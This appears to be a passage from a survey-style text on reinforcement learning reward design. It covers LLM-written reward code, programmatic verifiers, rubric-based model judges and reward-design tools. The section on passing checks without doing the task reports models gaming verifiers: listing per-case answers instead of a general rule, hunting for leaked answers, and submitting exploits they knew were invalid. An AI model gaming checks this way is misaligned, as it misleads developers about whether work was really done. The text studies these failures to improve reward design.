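Learned rewards have faults of their own, so some researchers have returned to programmed rewards and built better tools for writing and checking them. These tools can replace the trainer when a program can check whether the agent has done the task. For other tasks, a person usually still has to supply a score, a list of criteria or some comparisons.

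### Reward code written by language models

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to automate the trial and error of reward design. It gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed, and GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions. *Eureka* trained a policy with each one that ran, and used a separate task score, such as the success rate, to pick the best reward. GPT-4 then received a record of how each term in that reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 revised versions. Each search had five such rounds.

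Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Eureka had an advantage because it ran five searches per task and so tried up to 400 reward functions against the expert's one. But the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit the experts' rewards. Eureka also needed a person to define success beforehand by writing a score for each task, which it could then turn into a reward that an agent learns from easily.

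Ma and colleagues also replaced the automatic record with a person's typed comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The new reward produced a slower runner with a steadier gait, which a large majority of 20 users preferred. Although GPT-4 wrote the code, the person still acted as a trainer by commenting on the humanoid's running.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system that uses GPT-5 to split an instruction into subtasks, write rewards, score videos of the trained agent on each subtask and explain what went wrong. In one task, a humanoid had to walk to a package and push it to a target with both hands, but it learned to lean on the package with its torso instead. GPT-5 detected the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact at whichever hand was touching it less, so the humanoid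 earned nothing for progress unless it pushed with both hands.

On four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 out of 1 for following the instruction, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the experts' rewards. Eureka completed the tasks slightly more often, but sometimes by throwing the package. The scores came from GPT-4.1, and another model had helped to select the behaviour being scored, so the experiment doesn't show that people would approve of it.

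### What people saw in high-scoring policies

In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that runs different reward-writing methods under the same conditions. The researchers compared six methods, including Eureka and RDA, on tasks from four suites. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and a typical search trained 40 policies. REvolve, which keeps several groups of promising rewards instead of a single winner, did best on three of the four suites. The other methods had no consistent ranking.

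The researchers also tested 30 design choices one at a time, and only four clearly helped:

- showing the model its last four turns of work
- summarising the feedback
- using task success as the score
- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward

Adding a few simple choices to RDA produced two new methods that ranked first and second overall.

Two of the researchers then rated 257 video clips for whether the agent had completed the task and, in most suites, whether it had done so naturally. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

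| Suite | Rank correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (simple manipulation) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (helping patients) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

In Meta-World, the score and the viewer's judgment both depend on the same visible event, such as a button going down. But success in Assistax depends on contact and force, which are hard to see on camera. People gave high ratings to arms that seemed to be in the right place, even though the tool might not have been touching its target.

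By contrast, the humanoid scores were too generous. HumanoidBench's reward multiplies terms for posture, forward speed and low effort, none of which requires a normal gait. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of this reference reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. A high score therefore didn't rule out strange movement, though it didn't cause it, since low-scoring humanoids looked unnatural too. The researchers also wrote simple scripts that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these earned comparable rewards.

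One Assistax policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored low on a separate reward in the suite, which was meant to represent the patient's preferences. A programmed reward can therefore detect a danger that is hard to see on video, if the designer accounts for it.

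There were only two raters, both involved in the research, so the exact correlations are uncertain. They agreed with each other more about completion (0.83) than about naturalness (0.54). Replacing them with a model is also risky. On the highest-scoring policies, Claude Opus 5's completion ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. Human reviewers also found incorrect task descriptions and camera angles that hid the outcome.

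### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train a reasoning model called R1-Zero. A program compared the model's final answers to maths problems with the correct ones, and ran its code for programming problems on tests. A second reward of equal weight encouraged the model to put its reasoning and answer in the right format. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

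DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning because its researchers had seen models exploit them in large training runs. Retraining a reward model to counter this would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

But the checks didn't cover how the model wrote. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. It also used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety on general questions. The final stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek applied the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

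Rewards from automatic checks have since driven much of the progress in reasoning models, according to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026). In software, *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real issues, and the model's success rate reached 92% when it was told which code to change. Some settings also required a machine-checked proof that the code met a formal specification. Such a proof is stronger than a set of tests, but it covers only what the specification states. Of 266 larger tasks, 22 involved changes that affected nothing the specifications could describe.

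### Passing the check without doing the task

Ordinary tests leave wider gaps. *Veritas* (2026) took coding tasks that had carefully hand-written checks and removed one piece at a time from each correct solution. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still got full marks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that wrote stricter tests for another benchmark. These tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had passed the original ones. Stricter tests can also be unfair. On 53 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the project's first versions required details specific to the reference solution, so its researchers had to revise or remove them.

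*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains how a faulty check can make a model worse while its reward rises. Suppose a model writes correct code 15% of the time, wrong code that passes the tests 80% of the time, and code that fails them 5% of the time. Both kinds of passing code earn 1, but the wrong kind appears far more often, so training reinforces it more. If the policy has one preference number for each kind, an average policy-gradient update with a step size of 1 gives:

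| Kind of code | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15% | 14.7% |
| Wrong, but passes the tests | 80% | 80.7% |
| Fails the tests | 5% | 4.6% |

The pass rate rises although the model writes less correct code.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a subtle form of this behaviour. They asked models to find a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models instead listed the answer for each train, which passed a check that looked only at the answers. This happened in models trained with automatic checks, including GPT-5, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or other models without that training. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't prove that the training caused this.

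How often models cheat depends heavily on the opportunity:

- In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gave models tasks with tools, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3, from the same family as R1-Zero, had a rate of only 0.6%, and treats this as suggestive evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning.
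- *BAITBENCH* (2026) deliberately planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and judged 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents to be reward hacking. Prompting the agents to produce valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid.
- Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed the leaked answers from a set of hard coding problems. Nearly every model still tried to find them, for example by searching the project's history. Gui argues that models learn this habit from training tasks where the answer really is there to be found.

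Arunkumar and colleagues built a task to measure exactly how much damage a flawed check does. A set of rules allows or blocks a software agent's requests, and a language model has to explain which features of each request decided the outcome. A program can work out the true reasons, so the explanations can be scored exactly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against this exact score and against several flawed checks. The model's true score before this training was 0.731.

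| Check used in training | What earns a high reward | Final score on that check | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The real reasons and nothing else | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Sufficiency | Enough features to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | The real reasons, however many others are added | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | The right decision, whatever the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |

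Under the sufficiency check, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. The decision-only check did less harm because nearly every answer passed it, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each check preferred the worse of two explanations. The decision-only check did so half the time and the sufficiency check only 21% of the time, yet the sufficiency check did more damage. A check's error rate therefore matters less than whether the model can easily produce more of what the check wrongly rewards. In all ten repeat runs, the sufficiency check led to a lower true score than the exact reward, though by varying amounts.

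Developers can look for such weaknesses before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends feeding faulty answers to a checking program to see which ones it accepts. This finds bugs in the program, but someone still has to know which answers should fail.

### Written criteria scored by a model

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that a reward's agreement with the truth falls sharply once the check is no longer mechanical. For such tasks, developers often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for a particular question, and have a language model judge how well each answer meets them. The criteria for a medical question might be that the answer recommends urgent care and mentions a dangerous drug interaction.

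An earlier version of this idea needed only a short description. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 whether an agent's behaviour matched what a user wanted, and turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0. A "versatile" negotiating style, one of their examples, is easy to illustrate but hard to write as a formula. In a simple bargaining game, one example with an explanation was enough for GPT-3 to judge new offers accurately. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell by about 32%.

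A rubric lets people state what they want in words, without choosing measurements, and they can read and correct it later. But a model judge can misapply it. In one set of 500 tasks examined in *Veritas*, the judge changed its verdict on 72 when it scored the same input twice. It was supposed to accept numbers within 5% of the right value, but on 100 tasks it rejected numbers only 4% off.

As with learned rewards, consistent biases are more dangerous than random mistakes like these. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists length, flattery and an answer's claims about its own quality among the things that can bias a judge. For example, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites models that learned to add long evaluations of their own answers to get a higher score from the judge.

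Updating the rubric during training can help, but *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such updates respond only to behaviour the model has already shown. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on satisfying the same few. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. Random removal makes the reward harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria missing from the rubric.

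### Tools that keep a person involved

Other tools help people write a better formula by comparing it with their own judgements. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's. If there are no ties, it is

$$\frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

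Suppose a self-driving car's reward gives a successful trip a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an average return of 4, so it ranks above a parked car under this reward. A person would probably rather leave it parked. The four options (a successful trip, staying parked, a crash and the 90/10 mix) form six pairs. If the person ranks the other five pairs as the reward does, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Because every pair counts equally, a fairly high coefficient can hide a serious disagreement about the acceptable risk of a crash.

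Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between pairs of rewards for Booth and colleagues' hungry and thirsty agent. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. However, the rewards were ready-made, and the ranking came from the task's true score, which stood in for an expert's preferences. A real expert would have to spend time ranking runs. The coefficient also can't reveal a loophole that none of the ranked runs exploits.

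*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) describes a process that starts before anyone has written a formula. The designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. For example, avoiding tolls matters because it saves money, and driving smoothly matters because it spares passengers discomfort. The designer then finds something measurable for each underlying objective, such as the trip's cost in dollars or a passenger's satisfaction rating. If an agent can game one measurement, Shi and Knox suggest using several different ones, so that it can't easily game them all.

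The next step removes redundant measurements. The designer draws a graph of which quantities affect which others, and an algorithm picks the cheapest set that accounts for all the important ones. The last step sets the weights by asking a person about imaginary trips. Suppose only time and money matter. If the person would pay $5 to arrive ten minutes sooner, a minute is worth at least 50 cents to them. If they wouldn't pay $10, a minute is worth at most a dollar. The next question might ask about $7.50, since each answer should cut the remaining range roughly in half.

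This method needs far fewer answers than training a neural network on comparisons, because the person only has to settle a few weights. But it treats every answer as certain, so one mistake could permanently exclude the right weights. It also assumes the reward is a weighted sum, so it can't put safety strictly first. Shi and Knox worked out the process and its theory, but haven't yet tried it with an interactive system.

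Both tools depend on the same kind of judgement that Christiano and colleagues collected from people watching clips. With these tools, a person gives that judgement while someone is designing the reward, and the result is a formula that people can inspect.

### Which tasks suit a program and which suit a trainer

A programmed reward suits a task when only the result matters and a program can check it reliably. This is true of a competition maths problem, where only the final number matters, but not of walking, because people also care how the robot moves. Programs can also detect things that people can't see, such as the force on a patient's arm, and can score millions of attempts, which would exhaust a person.

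A trainer has the advantage when quality is easy to see but nobody has found a way to measure it, or when each user wants something different. Trainers also help when failed attempts can do damage. Language models can search for a good reward in a simulator, where BIRD could train 40 policies and discard most of them, but a physical robot might wear out or hurt someone before the search finished. MacGlashan and colleagues' trainer taught a real robot each new behaviour in under two minutes.

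Many tasks call for both hand-written rules and human feedback. DeepSeek checked maths answers with a program and used learned rewards for helpfulness. A care robot that scratches a patient could have a programmed limit on how hard it presses, while the patient judges whether the scratching helps.
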